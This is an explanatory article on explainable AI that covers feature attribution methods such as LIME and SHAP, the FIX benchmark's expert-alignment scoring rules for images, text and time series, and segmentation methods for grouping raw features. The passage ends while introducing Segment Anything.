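# Extracting feature groups that experts can interpret from images, text and time series

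## Why importance scores need features that already mean something

Interpretable feature extraction groups a machine-learning model's raw inputs into features that a specialist would recognise. For example, it might group the pixels of a scan into organs, or the words of a message into apologetic phrases. It is part of explainable artificial intelligence, which studies how people can find out why a model produced a particular output. The most common explanations in that field rank a model's inputs by importance. These rankings work fairly well for a table with a dozen named columns and much less well for an image, and the difference has little to do with how the ranking is calculated.

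### Features and attributions

A feature is one of the inputs a model uses to compute its output. In a table of patients, the features are the columns, such as age and blood pressure. They are the pixels' brightness values in a digital X-ray, the words or word fragments (tokens) in a text, and the individual readings in a time series. A *raw feature* is the smallest unit of input a model receives.

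A *feature attribution* method gives each feature a number for its contribution to one prediction. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey of the mathematics, distinguishes this task from causal analysis. A doctor generally cannot tell from these numbers what would happen if the patient's blood pressure fell.

Suppose a model scores the risk of heart disease as a weighted sum of two columns, adding 0.02 for every year of age and 0.01 for every unit of blood pressure. The average patient is 50 years old with a blood pressure of 130, and this patient is 70 with a blood pressure of 150. Age then contributes 0.02 × 20 = 0.4 and blood pressure 0.01 × 20 = 0.2, which add up to the full 0.6 difference between this patient's score and the average. A physician can dispute these contributions, since age might count for too much or the blood pressure reading might be wrong.

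Kovalerchuk, Ahmad and Teredesai (2020), in *Survey of Explainable Machine Learning with Visual and Granular Methods beyond Quasi-explanations*, object even to this simple case. They argue that a sum of blood pressure and temperature is not part of medical language, and that the weights in such a model depend on the units, so recording a length in metres instead of decimetres can reverse the order of importance of two columns. Contributions like the 0.4 and 0.2 above don't depend on the units, because a change of unit that makes a weight larger also makes the number it multiplies smaller. But the physician still has to accept that the contributions can be added together. Kovalerchuk and colleagues call an explanation in terms foreign to the user's field a "quasi-explanation".

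Suppose a model predicts pneumonia from a chest X-ray. An image of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels has a million raw features, so the attribution yields a million numbers. Radiologists look for findings, which are visible signs that a disease causes. An example from the post *What are radiological deep learning models actually learning?* is a patchy white appearance in the lungs, which can be a finding of pneumonia but also has other causes. A single pixel can't be patchy, so software usually shows the numbers as a heat map over the image, and the radiologist works out which finding, if any, lies under the areas where the colour is concentrated.

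This is still common practice. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Radiological Cardiovascular Imaging*, a systematic review of 28 studies, found that most of them used tools that highlight influential parts of the image after the model has made its prediction, and it suggests that such overlays suit the way radiologists look at images. That may well be true for showing location, but a highlighted spot over the lower left lung is compatible with several reasons for the prediction (the texture of the tissue, its brightness, the edge of the heart beside it), and the radiologist has to infer which one is likely.

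### How the standard methods arrive at their numbers

An early approach for images, from *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013), takes the derivative of a class score with respect to every pixel and ranks the pixels by the magnitude of that derivative. A pixel ranks high if a small change in it would change the score a lot.

LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, needs no access to the inside of the model. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced it in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016). For the X-ray, it runs like this:

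1. The user, or a program the user has picked, cuts the image into parts. These are usually *superpixels*, patches of neighbouring pixels that look alike. Say there are 50.
2. A list of 50 zeros and ones now describes any altered version of the image, with 1 for a part left as it was and 0 for a part greyed out. The original image is a list of 50 ones.
3. LIME draws many such lists at random, builds the altered images and records the model's probability of pneumonia for each.
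4. It weights each altered image by how close it is to the original.
5. It fits a linear model to these records, with one coefficient for each part, and keeps only a handful of parts. Their coefficients are the explanation.

In symbols, step 5 looks for the coefficients $w$ that minimise

$$\sum \pi(z)\,\bigl(f(z) - w \cdot z'\bigr)^2,$$

where $z'$ is a list of zeros and ones, $z$ the altered image that goes with it, $f(z)$ the model's output for that image and $\pi(z)$ its weight. If greying out the lower left lung costs about 0.4 of probability whatever else is visible, that part ends up with a coefficient of about 0.4. For text the parts are words, and switching one off means deleting it.

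Switching "off" part of an image can mean different things. Sokol and Flach (2020), in *Towards Faithful and Meaningful Interpretable Representations*, took a picture that a model had classified as an Eskimo dog with 83 per cent probability and covered all but one of its parts. The probability fell only to 77 per cent when they filled each covered part with its own average colour, but to 9 per cent when they used black.

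More importantly, the cutting in step 1 happens before the method starts, while every later step runs automatically. The published algorithm lists the cut-up input as a requirement, alongside the classifier. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged that this limits what the method can explain. If a model labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", no superpixel can account for the label, because the tint covers all of them.

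SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017) presented in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, scores each feature by how much adding it changes the prediction, averaged over all the orders in which the features could be added. Lundberg and Lee proved that only one additive attribution has three properties they consider desirable. The proof assumes a given way of dividing the input into parts that are either present or absent, so the scores are unique only once someone has chosen those parts.

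Whoever runs the method still has to decide how to group the features. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) defines attribution over components, which may be superpixels, time windows or subsets of columns. *DocXEval* (2026), which evaluates explanations for document-processing models, devotes a whole stage to defining masks that group features into meaningful units.

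### The hidden assumption

An attribution method gives each feature a score, but a better score does not help a reader who does not know what the feature means. *The Need for Interpretable Features* (Zytek, Arnaldo and colleagues, 2022) says that models "are only as interpretable as their features", a point that later authors often repeat in some form. *The FIX Benchmark* (Jin, Havaldar and colleagues, 2024) applies this idea to pixels and tokens. It argues that feature-based explanation rests on an unstated assumption that interpretable features are already available, and that this assumption typically holds only for low-dimensional data.

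Importance scores can expose a model's faults when readers understand the features being scored. In one of LIME's own demonstrations, Ribeiro and colleagues explained a classifier that sorted newsgroup messages into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94 per cent accuracy on held-out data. Among the words with the highest scores were "Posting", "Host" and "Re". Anyone who has seen an email knows that these words have no bearing on religion, so the fault was obvious. If the same scores had belonged to entries in an embedding (a list of numbers by which a model represents a word), the explanation would have been just as accurate, but nobody would have noticed the fault.

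Sokol and Flach go further, arguing that the parts define the question an explanation answers, yet researchers commonly take them as given or reuse those from an earlier paper. The assumption was therefore explicit in 2016 and became hidden later, largely through software defaults.

Changing the parts into which an image is divided can change the explanation even when the model and the method stay the same. *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (Telnoff, Boros and colleagues, 2026) tested this on scanned invoices, budgets and forms. Many pages in the dataset carry identification codes that give away the type of document, which is a known flaw. When the parts were blocks of printed text, LIME ranked the code as the most important part in 15 of 60 documents. With ordinary superpixels, the code was among the top five parts in only 5 of those 15. In the other ten, its average rank was about 39,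 because the small code had merged with the blank paper around it. The classifier was the same in both runs, but a person who saw only the superpixel version would probably have missed its reliance on the codes.

Other comparisons support this. Pihlgren and Främling (2024), in *Segmentation and Smoothing Affect Explanation Quality*, tried many combinations of settings for methods that hide parts of an image. The way the image was divided significantly affected explanation quality as they measured it, while the formula for calculating the scores, which most papers concentrate on, made little difference. Schallner, Rabold and colleagues (2019), in *Effect of Superpixel Aggregation on Explanations in LIME*, compared LIME's output on biological images with areas that a person had marked. The match varied strongly with the superpixel method and was worst for Quick-Shift, the method LIME relied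 on.

This evidence does not quite prove that the scores improve because the parts are meaningful. Telnoff and colleagues also measured how well repeated runs of LIME agreed with one another. Text blocks did far better than Quick-Shift superpixels, with an average rank correlation of 0.933 against 0.432. A plain grid of sixteen rectangles did better still, at 0.975, which shows that scores can be stable even when the parts mean nothing to an archivist. Some of the gain comes from having fewer parts to estimate.

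### From raw features to expert features

An explanation needs *feature groups* instead of single pixels. A feature group is a set of raw features treated as one unit. Jin and colleagues write a group as a mask $g$, a list of $d$ zeros and ones, where $d$ is the number of raw features in the input and $g_i = 1$ if feature $i$ belongs to the group. If a seventeen-word sentence about a hard climb ends with "made it worth it", the mask for that phrase is thirteen zeros followed by four ones.

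A mask can select any set of pixels or words, even a useless one. An *expert feature* is a feature group that specialists in a field already use when they reason about the task. Surgeons discuss safety in terms of organs and other anatomical structures, so a mask that covers the gallbladder in a surgical image is an expert feature, while a mask of the same size scattered randomly across the image is not.

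Raw features fall short of this standard in ways worth keeping apart, because the remedies differ.

Pixels and tokens are so fine-grained that each one means almost nothing in relation to the whole input. Any sensible way of grouping them into larger features helps, even a crude one.

**The meaning lies in a combination.** The phrase about the climb comes from *CafGa* (Boyle, Cheng and colleagues, 2025), which presents a tool that lets people group the words of a text before scoring them. "Made it worth it" turns the sentence from complaint to praise, and none of its words does so alone. A related problem arises when the model itself combines words. Suppose a classifier flags a review as negative only if "not" and "good" both occur. SHAP gives all the credit to whichever word it adds second, so on average each gets half, and the reader sees two equally important words, neither of which is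 a complaint. *Higher-Order Feature Attribution* (Butler, Feng and Djurić, 2025) observes that attributions are straightforward to interpret when features act independently and less clear when they interact. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), which introduced integrated gradients, a widely used successor to the simple derivative, acknowledges at the end that it does not address interactions. Scoring larger parts of the text does not solve the problem if a boundary between parts splits the phrase.

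Boyle and colleagues have some evidence that people draw these boundaries better than software does. Ten participants grouped the words of various texts, and four other people picked the most helpful of three explanations for each text. They chose the explanation with human-made groups 64 per cent of the time, compared with 28 and 8 per cent for two automatic methods. Four judges are very few, and they all worked with AI, so the result concerns what developers find helpful.

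**Different users need different features.** Zytek and colleagues built a tool for six clinicians who wanted to predict complications after heart surgery. The model used summaries such as a patient's average pulse, but the clinicians wanted the pulse curve itself. *Building explainability into the components of machine-learning models* (Zewe, 2022), a news report on the same research, describes learning scientists with the opposite preference. They wanted a single broad feature called "participation" rather than the number of posts a student had made on a forum. No single grouping would have satisfied both groups, so anyone designing a method to extract meaningful features has to decide which users those features should be meaningful to.

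### What Zytek and colleagues found in practice

The fullest evidence that features cause users more trouble than methods do comes from five fields in which Zytek and colleagues had worked: child welfare, online education, cybersecurity, heart surgery and satellite monitoring. In the most telling case, child welfare, social workers in the United States used a risk score from 1 to 20 to help decide which reports of possible abuse to investigate. The score came from a linear regression, one of the most transparent kinds of model, with more than 400 features. People had written those features by hand in ordinary language, so they were interpretable by the usual standard.

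In user studies, the researchers showed the screeners how much each feature had contributed to the score. They report that most of the confusion and distrust came from the features, not from the model or the type of explanation. Some features were awkwardly worded, like "role of child is sibling is FALSE". Others, such as whether the family received food aid, seemed unrelated to abuse. One screener saw that two missing dates of birth for the parents had lowered the risk score, and could not imagine that this was "protective".

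Zytek and colleagues give no count to support "most", so it is the considered judgement of people who sat with the users rather than a measured proportion. The original study, *Sibyl* (2021), also identified these feature contributions as the promising tool for the screeners, but left their effect on actual decisions to later research. Screeners could evidently find the scores useful and still have trouble understanding what the scores referred to.

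From the five cases the researchers drew up a taxonomy of properties that a feature can have.

| Property | A feature has it if ... | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Predictive | it correlates with what the model predicts | horsepower, for a car's top speed |
| Model-compatible | the model accepts its format | a colour turned into a yes-or-no column |
| Model-ready | it has the exact form used in training | horsepower on a normalised scale |
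| Readable | users know the words or codes | "age", unlike "x12" |
| Human-worded | users would phrase it that way | "the child has no siblings", unlike "the child has siblings: FALSE" |
| Understandable | it refers to something real that users can reason about | age, unlike the logarithm of humidity |
| Meaningful | users have reason to link it to the outcome | horsepower again, unlike missing dates of birth in the abuse score |
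| Abstract concept | experts combine several measurements into it | "participation", from videos watched and homework attempted |
| Trackable | users can trace it to the raw data | average pulse, shown beside the pulse curve |
| Simulatable | users could recompute it themselves | total miles driven per year |

Developers mostly need the properties at the top of the table. People who make decisions with a model's help mostly need some of the others, depending on their job. For example, security analysts wanted features they could trace to the original network logs, because the logs contained the domain names they had to investigate.

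The researchers also reviewed 106 papers from 19 leading venues, published since 2015, that mention interpretable features or a close equivalent. Forty-nine claimed to generate such features, but only 18 of those gave any concrete definition of one. Seven of the 106 papers defined interpretable features as those that people had selected or engineered, or similar ones. The 400 child-welfare features would have met that definition. Only one paper had measured interpretability by asking users. Readers therefore could not check most of the claims to produce interpretable features.

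Most of this experience comes from tabular data or from time series that engineers had reduced to columns, though the satellite case used only time series. Zytek and colleagues say that images and text need a separate discussion. A pixel is model-ready, and it is trivially trackable because it is already raw data, but it has hardly any of the properties that the social workers found lacking. Experts who struggle with columns written in English are therefore unlikely to do better with pixels.

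Zytek and colleagues acknowledge reasons not to rewrite features for the user's comfort. An explanation in terms other than the model's own may be less faithful to what the model did. Someone could conceal the influence of race on a prediction of reoffending by folding it into a broad feature called "socioeconomic factors". And a model restricted to features that people already find meaningful cannot turn up a pattern that nobody expected. For example, no archivist would use the identification codes in the scanned documents to tell an invoice from a budget, so an explanation confined to expert features might have left them out. Lost accuracy seems a lesser worry, because Zytek told Zewe that a child-welfare model retrained on interpretable features alone performed almost as well as before, though the article gives no figure.

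### Why experts cannot simply supply the features

The obvious remedy is to ask experts to define the features. This is feasible for a table because a column means the same thing in every row. Someone who rewords "role of child is sibling" has reworded it for every family in the file. In an image, the pixel in row 400 and column 250 may show lung in one patient and rib in the next, so the expert has to draw a new mask for each X-ray. Sokol and Flach accept that parts chosen by the user are usually better than automatic ones, but add that a procedure that relies on a person cannot be automated or scaled up.

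Jin and colleagues point out that outlining the organs in surgical images requires trained specialists and a lot of their time. Even for their own benchmark, they had expert annotations for only two of the six datasets.

Jin and colleagues found that experts often have a sense of what the right features are but find it hard to put into mathematics. This makes it hard for an expert to write down a rule once and have a computer apply it to every image. Even a threshold on a single column of data can be hard to set. Kovalerchuk and colleagues remark that a doctor is sure that high blood pressure matters for the heart, but much less sure at what number "high" begins. A rule for "patchy white appearance in the lungs" would have to specify how white, over how large an area, how uneven, and where the lung ends. A radiologist who spots the patch in a second may never have had to answer any of those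 questions.

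## Getting experts to state which features count

A radiologist who can't put "patchy" into numbers can still outline features by hand, image by image, or help write a formula that scores how closely any group of pixels resembles something a radiologist would recognise. Jin and colleagues call the outlined features *explicit* expert features and those captured by a formula *implicit*. Researchers later judge extraction programs against these outlines or formulas, so a mistake in them can make a good program look bad.

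The experts' criteria are expressed as a function called ExpertAlign, which takes a feature group $\hat g$ and the input $x$ it came from, and returns a number, nominally from 0 (no use to the expert) to 1. The FIX benchmark defines such a function for each of six tasks. According to DebugML, the blog of the research group behind the benchmark, the specialists who helped set the criteria included gallbladder surgeons and supernova cosmologists.

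| Task | Inputs | Expert features | Where they come from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallbladder surgery | 1,015 video images | liver, gallbladder, hepatocystic triangle | surgeons' outlines |
| Chest X-rays | 28,868 X-rays | 14 structures, such as the heart and the left lung | a segmentation model's outlines |
| Mass maps | 110,000 simulated maps of cosmic matter | voids and clusters | a formula |
| Supernovae | 7,848 simulated light curves | straight stretches of the curve | a formula |
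| Politeness | 22,800 conversation snippets in four languages | categories of words, such as apologies | a formula based on word lists |
| Emotion | 58,000 Reddit comments | words close together in emotional tone | a formula based on a psychological model |

### Drawing the features by hand

Surgeons in the United States remove more than 750,000 gallbladders a year through small incisions, watching a video feed from inside the abdomen. Bile duct injury is a common complication, and Jin and colleagues cite an estimate that 97 per cent of these injuries come from misreading the view. Before making any irreversible cut, surgeons therefore establish the "critical view of safety" by locating the organs that show where it is safe to operate. The model has to mark the safe and unsafe areas. The expert features are outlines of the liver, the gallbladder and the hepatocystic triangle, a small area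 between the liver and the bile ducts.

With outlines available, the same formula works for every task:

$$\text{ExpertAlign}(\hat g, x) = \max_{g^\star \in G^\star(x)} \frac{|\hat g \cap g^\star|}{|\hat g \cup g^\star|}$$

Here $G^\star(x)$ is the set of expert masks for the image. The fraction is the *intersection over union* (IoU), the number of pixels in both masks divided by the number in at least one of them. If the gallbladder covers 1,000 pixels and a proposed group covers 1,200, with 800 in common, the IoU is 800 / 1,400, or about 0.57. The formula takes the group's highest IoU with any organ's mask.

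Experts have to describe very little with this approach. The surgeons only had to recognise organs, which they do every day, without defining them. But every image needs its own outlines, and the surgical dataset is by far the smallest of the six.

For the chest X-rays, Jin and colleagues could not find a dataset with both disease labels and anatomical outlines, so they produced the outlines with a pre-trained segmentation model from TorchXRayVision, a software library for chest X-rays. They needed about 404,000 outlines (14 structures in each of 28,868 images), which would have taken a radiologist more than 6,700 hours to draw by hand at one minute each.

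A program rather than a radiologist drew the masks, although Jin and colleagues count this as one of their two tasks with explicit expert features. A high score shows that a group matches the program's outline of, for example, the heart. If the program misplaces the edge of a lung clouded by fluid, an extraction method that finds the true edge loses points. This may matter little for large structures with clear borders, but the paper gives no error rate for the masks, so a reader can't tell.

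A more serious problem, which even perfect outlines would not fix, is that these masks show anatomy and not the findings that radiologists look for. When a group lies entirely inside a mask, its IoU is the fraction of the mask it covers. A group that exactly traces a white patch filling 5 per cent of the lung therefore scores 0.05 against the lung, while a group that traces a healthy lung scores 1. Jin and colleagues justify the choice by pointing out that radiology reports commonly refer to anatomical structures, but reports often do so to say where a finding is. The X-ray task is better understood as a test of whether a method can recover anatomy, which is only part of what a radiologist would want from an explanation.

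### Writing a rule instead

Experts only have to spend time on a rule once, and then a computer can apply it to any number of inputs. Jin and colleagues advise anyone who adds a task without outlines to write a scoring function in consultation with specialists. (A follow-up benchmark, T-FIX, uses criteria written as sentences instead.) But a rule has to capture what the experts meant, and each of the four rules in the original benchmark departs from that somewhat.

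#### Voids and clusters in maps of matter

A mass map is an image of how matter is spread across a patch of sky. The maps in the benchmark are simulations of 66 by 66 pixels, and the model has to predict two numbers from them: $\Omega_m$, the share of matter in the universe's total energy, and $\sigma_8$, a measure of how much the density of matter fluctuates. Nobody knows how to measure either number directly. Cosmologists think about these maps in terms of *voids*, large regions with less matter than average, and *clusters*, small regions with far more.

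The rule works as follows:

1. Label a pixel "void" if its value is below 0 and "cluster" if its value is more than three times the map's standard deviation. All other pixels are neither.
2. Compute $P_v$ and $P_c$, the shares of void and cluster pixels in the group. Their sum is the *ratio*.
3. Divide each share by the ratio to get $P'_v$ and $P'_c$, the shares among void and cluster pixels alone.
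4. Compute the *purity*, which is highest when these pixels are all of one kind:

$$\text{Purity} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(2 + P'_v \log_2 P'_v + P'_c \log_2 P'_c\right)$$

5. Multiply purity by ratio to get ExpertAlign.

In one of the paper's examples, 86.3 per cent of a group's pixels are void and 0.8 per cent are cluster. The ratio of void and cluster pixels to all pixels in the group is therefore 0.863 + 0.008 = 0.871. Among the void and cluster pixels, the shares are 0.863 / 0.871 ≈ 0.991 and 0.008 / 0.871 ≈ 0.009. The two logarithmic terms add up to about −0.075, so the purity is ½ × (2 − 0.075) ≈ 0.96. The score is 0.96 × 0.871 ≈ 0.84. It is 0.16 below 1 mostly because 12.9 per cent of the pixels are neither void nor cluster.

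However, the formula doesn't match its description. Jin and colleagues write that purity is 0 when there are equal numbers of void and cluster pixels. Then both shares are ½, the logarithmic terms add up to −1, and the printed formula gives ½ × (2 − 1) = 0.5. The formula $1 + P'_v \log_2 P'_v + P'_c \log_2 P'_c$ would fit the description.

This would change the score in the example above only slightly, from 0.84 to 0.81, but it matters a great deal for the mixed groups that the rule is supposed to mark down. A group that is half void and half cluster scores 0 under the description but 0.5 under the printed formula, the same as a group that is half void and half unremarkable pixels.

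Neither version accounts for where the pixels are. A void is a large region. Yet a group of slightly dark pixels scattered across the whole map gets a perfect 1 because it contains only "void" pixels, even though a cosmologist would not recognise it as a structure.

#### Straight stretches in supernova light curves

A supernova is an exploding star, and its light curve records how bright it looks over time through several colour filters. The benchmark uses simulated observations from the Legacy Survey of Space and Time, a telescope survey, and the model has to classify the object. The readings come at irregular intervals, with gaps. According to Jin and colleagues, a group of readings is easier for astrophysicists to interpret when the brightness in one filter follows a straight line:

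$$\text{ExpertAlign} = \max_{w}\,(p_w \times d_w)$$

For each filter $w$, the rule fits a straight line to the group's readings through that filter. $p_w$ is the share of readings that lie within a set margin of the line, and $d_w$ is the share of time windows that contain at least one reading, so gaps lower the score. If 9 of 12 readings lie close enough to the line and 8 of 10 windows contain a reading, the filter's score is 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.6. The formula keeps the highest score across all filters.

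The formula gives high scores to straight segments and doesn't measure activity, so flat readings from before the explosion, when the brightness barely changes, can score as high as the steep rise that follows. This is a problem because astronomers need to concentrate scarce telescope time on periods of activity, according to the project's website, BrachioLab's *FIX*. A straight line also fits badly at the top of a peak, yet Jin and colleagues count peaks and troughs, up to six of them, to estimate how many distinct expert features a light curve can contain.

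The score also works poorly for very small groups. A straight line passes exactly through any two readings, so $p_w$ is always 1 for a pair. Only $d_w$ can keep a pair's score down, and only if the time windows extend well beyond the pair. The printed definition does not specify where the windows start or how many there are.

#### Politeness in four languages

The politeness task uses messages between Wikipedia editors in English, Spanish, Chinese and Japanese. Native speakers rated each message from −2 (very rude) to 2 (very polite), and the model predicts the rating. The expert knowledge is in *lexica*, lists of words that researchers sorted into categories based on earlier work on politeness. The English lexicon has a category for gratitude ("appreciate", "thank you") and one for apologies ("sorry", "apologies"). Other categories indicate rudeness.

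A language model turns every word in a category into an embedding, and the average of these embeddings, the *centroid* $c$, represents the category. The score of a group is then

$$\text{ExpertAlign} = \max_{c}\;\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\cos(e_i, c),$$

where $n$ is the number of words in the group and $e_i$ is the embedding of the $i$-th word. The cosine measures how similar two embeddings are, with 1 for embeddings that point in the same direction. In words, the formula averages the similarity of the group's words to each category and keeps the category that fits best. Words in a group don't have to be neighbours in the text.

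Each language has its own lexicon and so its own scores. Jin and colleagues explain that politeness in Japan often involves acknowledging the place of others, while in Spanish-speaking countries it focuses on mutual respect. A single translated list would have missed this difference. The rule takes little effort to apply, but extending it to another language requires someone to compile a new lexicon.

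The paper's examples of well-aligned groups show how loose the match can be. They come from an editor's apology for running a spellchecker over a vandalised page. "My" and "apology" make a sensible pair, but Jin and colleagues also list "spellchecker", "vandalized", "little" and "slower" as one group, and it is hard to see how a psychologist would use it.

The scale is also misleading. Putting all the words of a message into one group requires no judgement, yet it scores about 0.61 on average. A reader who sees a score of 0.61 for a new method may think it is more than halfway to perfect, when it does no better than putting every word in one group.

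#### Emotion as a position on a circle

For the Reddit comments, the model has to identify which of 27 emotions a comment expresses. The rule relies on the *circumplex model of affect*, which the psychologist James Russell proposed in 1980. It places every emotion on a circle with two axes. *Valence* runs from negative to positive, and *arousal* from calm to intense.

To place words on this circle, Jin and colleagues take embeddings of sentences such as "I feel happy". They average five emotions for each end of each axis. For example, happy, pleased, delighted, excited and satisfied define positive valence. Then they project the embedding of each word in a group onto the plane through these axes, scaled so that the circle has a radius of 1. Two distances describe a group of $n$ words:

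$$\text{Signal} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{w \in \hat g}\Bigl|\,\lVert \text{Proj}(w)\rVert - 1\,\Bigr|, \qquad \text{Relatedness} = \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i,j}\lVert \text{Proj}(w_i) - \text{Proj}(w_j)\rVert$$

Signal is the average distance of the words from the circle, and relatedness is their average distance from one another. Despite the names, lower is better for both. The score combines them:

$$\text{ExpertAlign}(\hat g, x) = \tanh\bigl(\exp(-\text{Signal}\cdot\text{Relatedness})\bigr)$$

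Since neither distance can be negative, the exponential is at most 1. The highest possible score is therefore tanh(1), or about 0.76.

Multiplying the distances causes a bigger problem, because a group gets the top score of 0.76 whenever either distance is zero. A single word has no distance from itself, so its relatedness is zero and it gets the top score whatever it means, even if it is "puppy", which Jin and colleagues use as their example of a word that a model might wrongly associate with joy. Two words at opposite ends of the valence axis also get the top score if both lie exactly on the circle. Adding the distances instead would prevent both results.

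The published results don't fit the formula either. If every single word scores 0.76, the average must be 0.76, but Jin and colleagues report 0.118. The first version of the paper, from September 2024, reports 0.577 for single words and 0.960 for whole comments, so whole comments scored higher, the reverse of the final version. Those scores don't fit either of the formulas in that version. The one in the appendix includes the tanh, which makes 0.960 impossible, and the one in the main text omits it, which would give single words a score of exactly 1.

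These mismatches, like the one for the mass maps, could be misprints in formulas that the researchers programmed correctly, or they could be errors in the program. The source code could show which, but the paper can't. The research group's package, *exlib*, is available on PyPI, the public repository for Python software, where its page lists FIX among the projects that use it heavily. Anyone who plans to reuse the purity or emotion rule should compare the code with the paper first, and until then the emotion scores in particular deserve little weight.

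The circle itself may also be too coarse. Expression-recognition systems persistently fail on a few rare emotions, and Huynh, Nguyen and Kim (2026), in *The Circumplex Degeneracy Behind the Rare-Class Limit in Affect Recognition*, attribute this to the circle, where valence and arousal do not separate those emotions well enough. They conclude that no choice of training objective can fully make up for this. They studied expression recognition, not Reddit comments, but a rule that measures relatedness by distance on the same circle would presumably treat words for two such emotions as nearly the same.

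### Why single pixels and words score so well

In three of these four rules, breaking a group into its raw features can never lower the average score. For politeness, this follows from a general fact about averages:

$$\max_{c}\;\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\cos(e_i, c)\;\le\;\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_{c}\,\cos(e_i, c)$$

The left side is the group's score when all its words must share one category. The right side is the average score of the same words, each scored against its own best category. Suppose "sorry" has a similarity of 0.9 to apologies and 0.3 to gratitude, and "thanks" has the reverse. The group then scores 0.6, while the average of the individual scores is 0.9.

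The inequality holds for good groups as well as for those that mix apologies with thanks, which it is reasonable to mark down. Any psychologist would recognise "Please accept my apology" as a unit, but its score can at most equal that of its four words taken separately.

In a mass map, a single pixel scores 1 if it belongs to a void or cluster and 0 otherwise. The average score of a group's pixels is therefore the group's ratio, and the group's score is that ratio multiplied by its purity, which is at most 1. In the emotion task, the formula as printed gives each word on its own the maximum score.

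Jin and colleagues report that individual words appear to be the most expert-aligned features for both text tasks. For politeness, their formula guarantees that no other way of grouping the words can score higher than single words, so the result isn't evidence that psychologists think one word at a time. These rules can still detect a bad group, but they can't show that grouping helped, even though features were grouped because single pixels and tokens mean so little.

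Outlines don't have this weakness, because the IoU depends on size. One pixel from a 1,000-pixel gallbladder has an IoU of 0.001. A rule could avoid the weakness too by setting a minimum size or, for the mass maps, requiring that the pixels touch.

Jin and colleagues limit the damage by using the scores only for evaluation. Methods in the benchmark may learn from the prediction task but not from the scores. They explain that outlines are too expensive to collect in the numbers that training requires, and that the implicit features are "by no means comprehensive". A program trained directly on the mass-map rule could get the best possible score by returning every dark pixel as its own group.

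### When experts disagree

All of these functions assume that there is one expert opinion to align with, but specialists often differ. Ohman and Koufakou (2026), in *Quality and Agreement in Multilabel Emotion Annotation*, describe emotion annotation as inherently subjective. They object that most language-processing projects still assume a single "gold" label, typically from a majority vote, and treat the variation between annotators as noise.

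Disagreement between experts' outlines limits the scores that a method can reach. Suppose two surgeons outline the same square structure, and one draws every edge five pixels further out. If the structure is 200 pixels wide, the IoU of the two outlines is 200² / 210², or about 0.91. If it is 40 pixels wide, the IoU is 40² / 50², or 0.64, so a program that reproduced one surgeon's outline perfectly would score only 0.64 against the other's. The same difference in drawing therefore lowers the IoU far more for something the size of the hepatocystic triangle than for the liver.

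Jin and colleagues leave conflicting expert opinions to future work, and they do not report how closely two surgeons' outlines agree. Without that figure, nobody can tell whether a score of 0.6 on the surgical images means the method is poor or that it does about as well as a second surgeon would.

When surgeons' outlines conflict, a researcher can take a majority vote for each pixel. This gives one mask, but it may be a shape that no surgeon drew. The researcher could instead include every surgeon's outline, since the IoU formula already takes the best match among all masks for an image. A group would then get full credit for agreeing with any one surgeon, but scores would rise with the number of annotators, because each new outline is another chance to match. When the disagreement is between communities, separate standards make more sense, as with the four politeness lexica.

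Disagreement between experts is harder to see when a formula is used, because someone settled it before any scores were computed. The mass-map rule counts a pixel as part of a cluster if it is above three standard deviations, a threshold Jin and colleagues took from earlier studies. A cosmologist who preferred two would get different clusters and different scores from the same maps, but the results would not show that experts disagreed about the threshold.

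The main reason to trust the formulas is that experts helped write them. The paper's authors include four members of a physics and astronomy department and two surgeons, which is more expert involvement than in most work on interpretable features. But the paper describes no test of whether other specialists agree with the scores the formulas produce. Researchers could run one with little effort by showing pairs of groups to a few cosmologists who did not help write the rule and counting how often they prefer the group with the higher score. A good first pair would be a real void and a scattering of slightly dark pixels.

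## Cutting an input into candidate groups

Outlines and scoring rules are ways to judge a feature group, but a method must first propose one. The method that takes the least effort is a *segmenter*, which cuts an input into pieces without any information about what they mean and needs no training on the task. The same program can cut up an X-ray, a holiday photograph and a map of matter, but it doesn't account for a radiologist's interest in the edge of the heart.

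### Patches and superpixels

The simplest method cuts an image into a grid of equal *patches*. A 7 by 7 grid divides a 224 by 224 pixel image into 49 squares. This method takes almost no computing, covers every pixel exactly once and has only one setting, the size of the squares. But the squares don't follow the outlines of organs. If a liver fills the area of 16 patches, a patch entirely inside it has an IoU of 1/16 with the liver, and a patch on its edge also contains whatever is next to it.

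Superpixel methods put boundaries where the image changes. *A Super-pixel-based Approach to the Stable Interpretation of Neural Networks* (Gong, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes the common ones. SLIC and Quickshift both treat a pixel as a point with five coordinates, three for colour and two for position, so two pixels are close if they have similar colours and are near each other in the image. SLIC spreads a chosen number of centres over the image, assigns each pixel to the closest centre, moves each centre to the average of its pixels, and repeats the last two steps until little changes. Quickshift links each pixel to its nearest neighbour in a more crowded part of this space. Pixels whose links lead to the same peak in density form one superpixel. The user sets the maximum length of a link instead of the number of superpixels.

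*Watershed* treats the image as a landscape, usually with ridges where brightness changes sharply. Simulated water rises from the low points, and a boundary forms wherever two pools meet.

These methods are fast and work on images that look nothing like photographs, but they use only colour and brightness. *Owen-based Semantics and Hierarchy-Aware Explanation (O-Shap)* (2026), which compares several ways of cutting images for SHAP, reports that SLIC can join unrelated pixels and break up features that belong together. In a surgical image, a reflection from the lamp may become a separate piece, and a shadow may split the liver in two. In a chest X-ray, the heart and the liver below it are about equally white, so brightness alone doesn't show the boundary between them.

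The two kinds of error affect an explanation differently. If a piece covers parts of both the liver and the gallbladder, it can get a high score, but the surgeon can't tell which organ is responsible. If the gallbladder is split into five pieces, the model may still recognise it from the other four when one is greyed out. The prediction then barely changes, so every piece gets a low score, and a surgeon could easily conclude that the model didn't use the gallbladder.

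### Segment Anything

The Segment Anything Model (SAM), which Meta released in 2023, learned from examples where to put boundaries. Its training data contained 11 million images and more than a billion masks, according to *Adapting Segment Anything Model 3 for Concept-Driven Lesion Segmentation in Medical Images* (2026). A user clicks on a point or draws a box, and SAM returns a mask of the object there.

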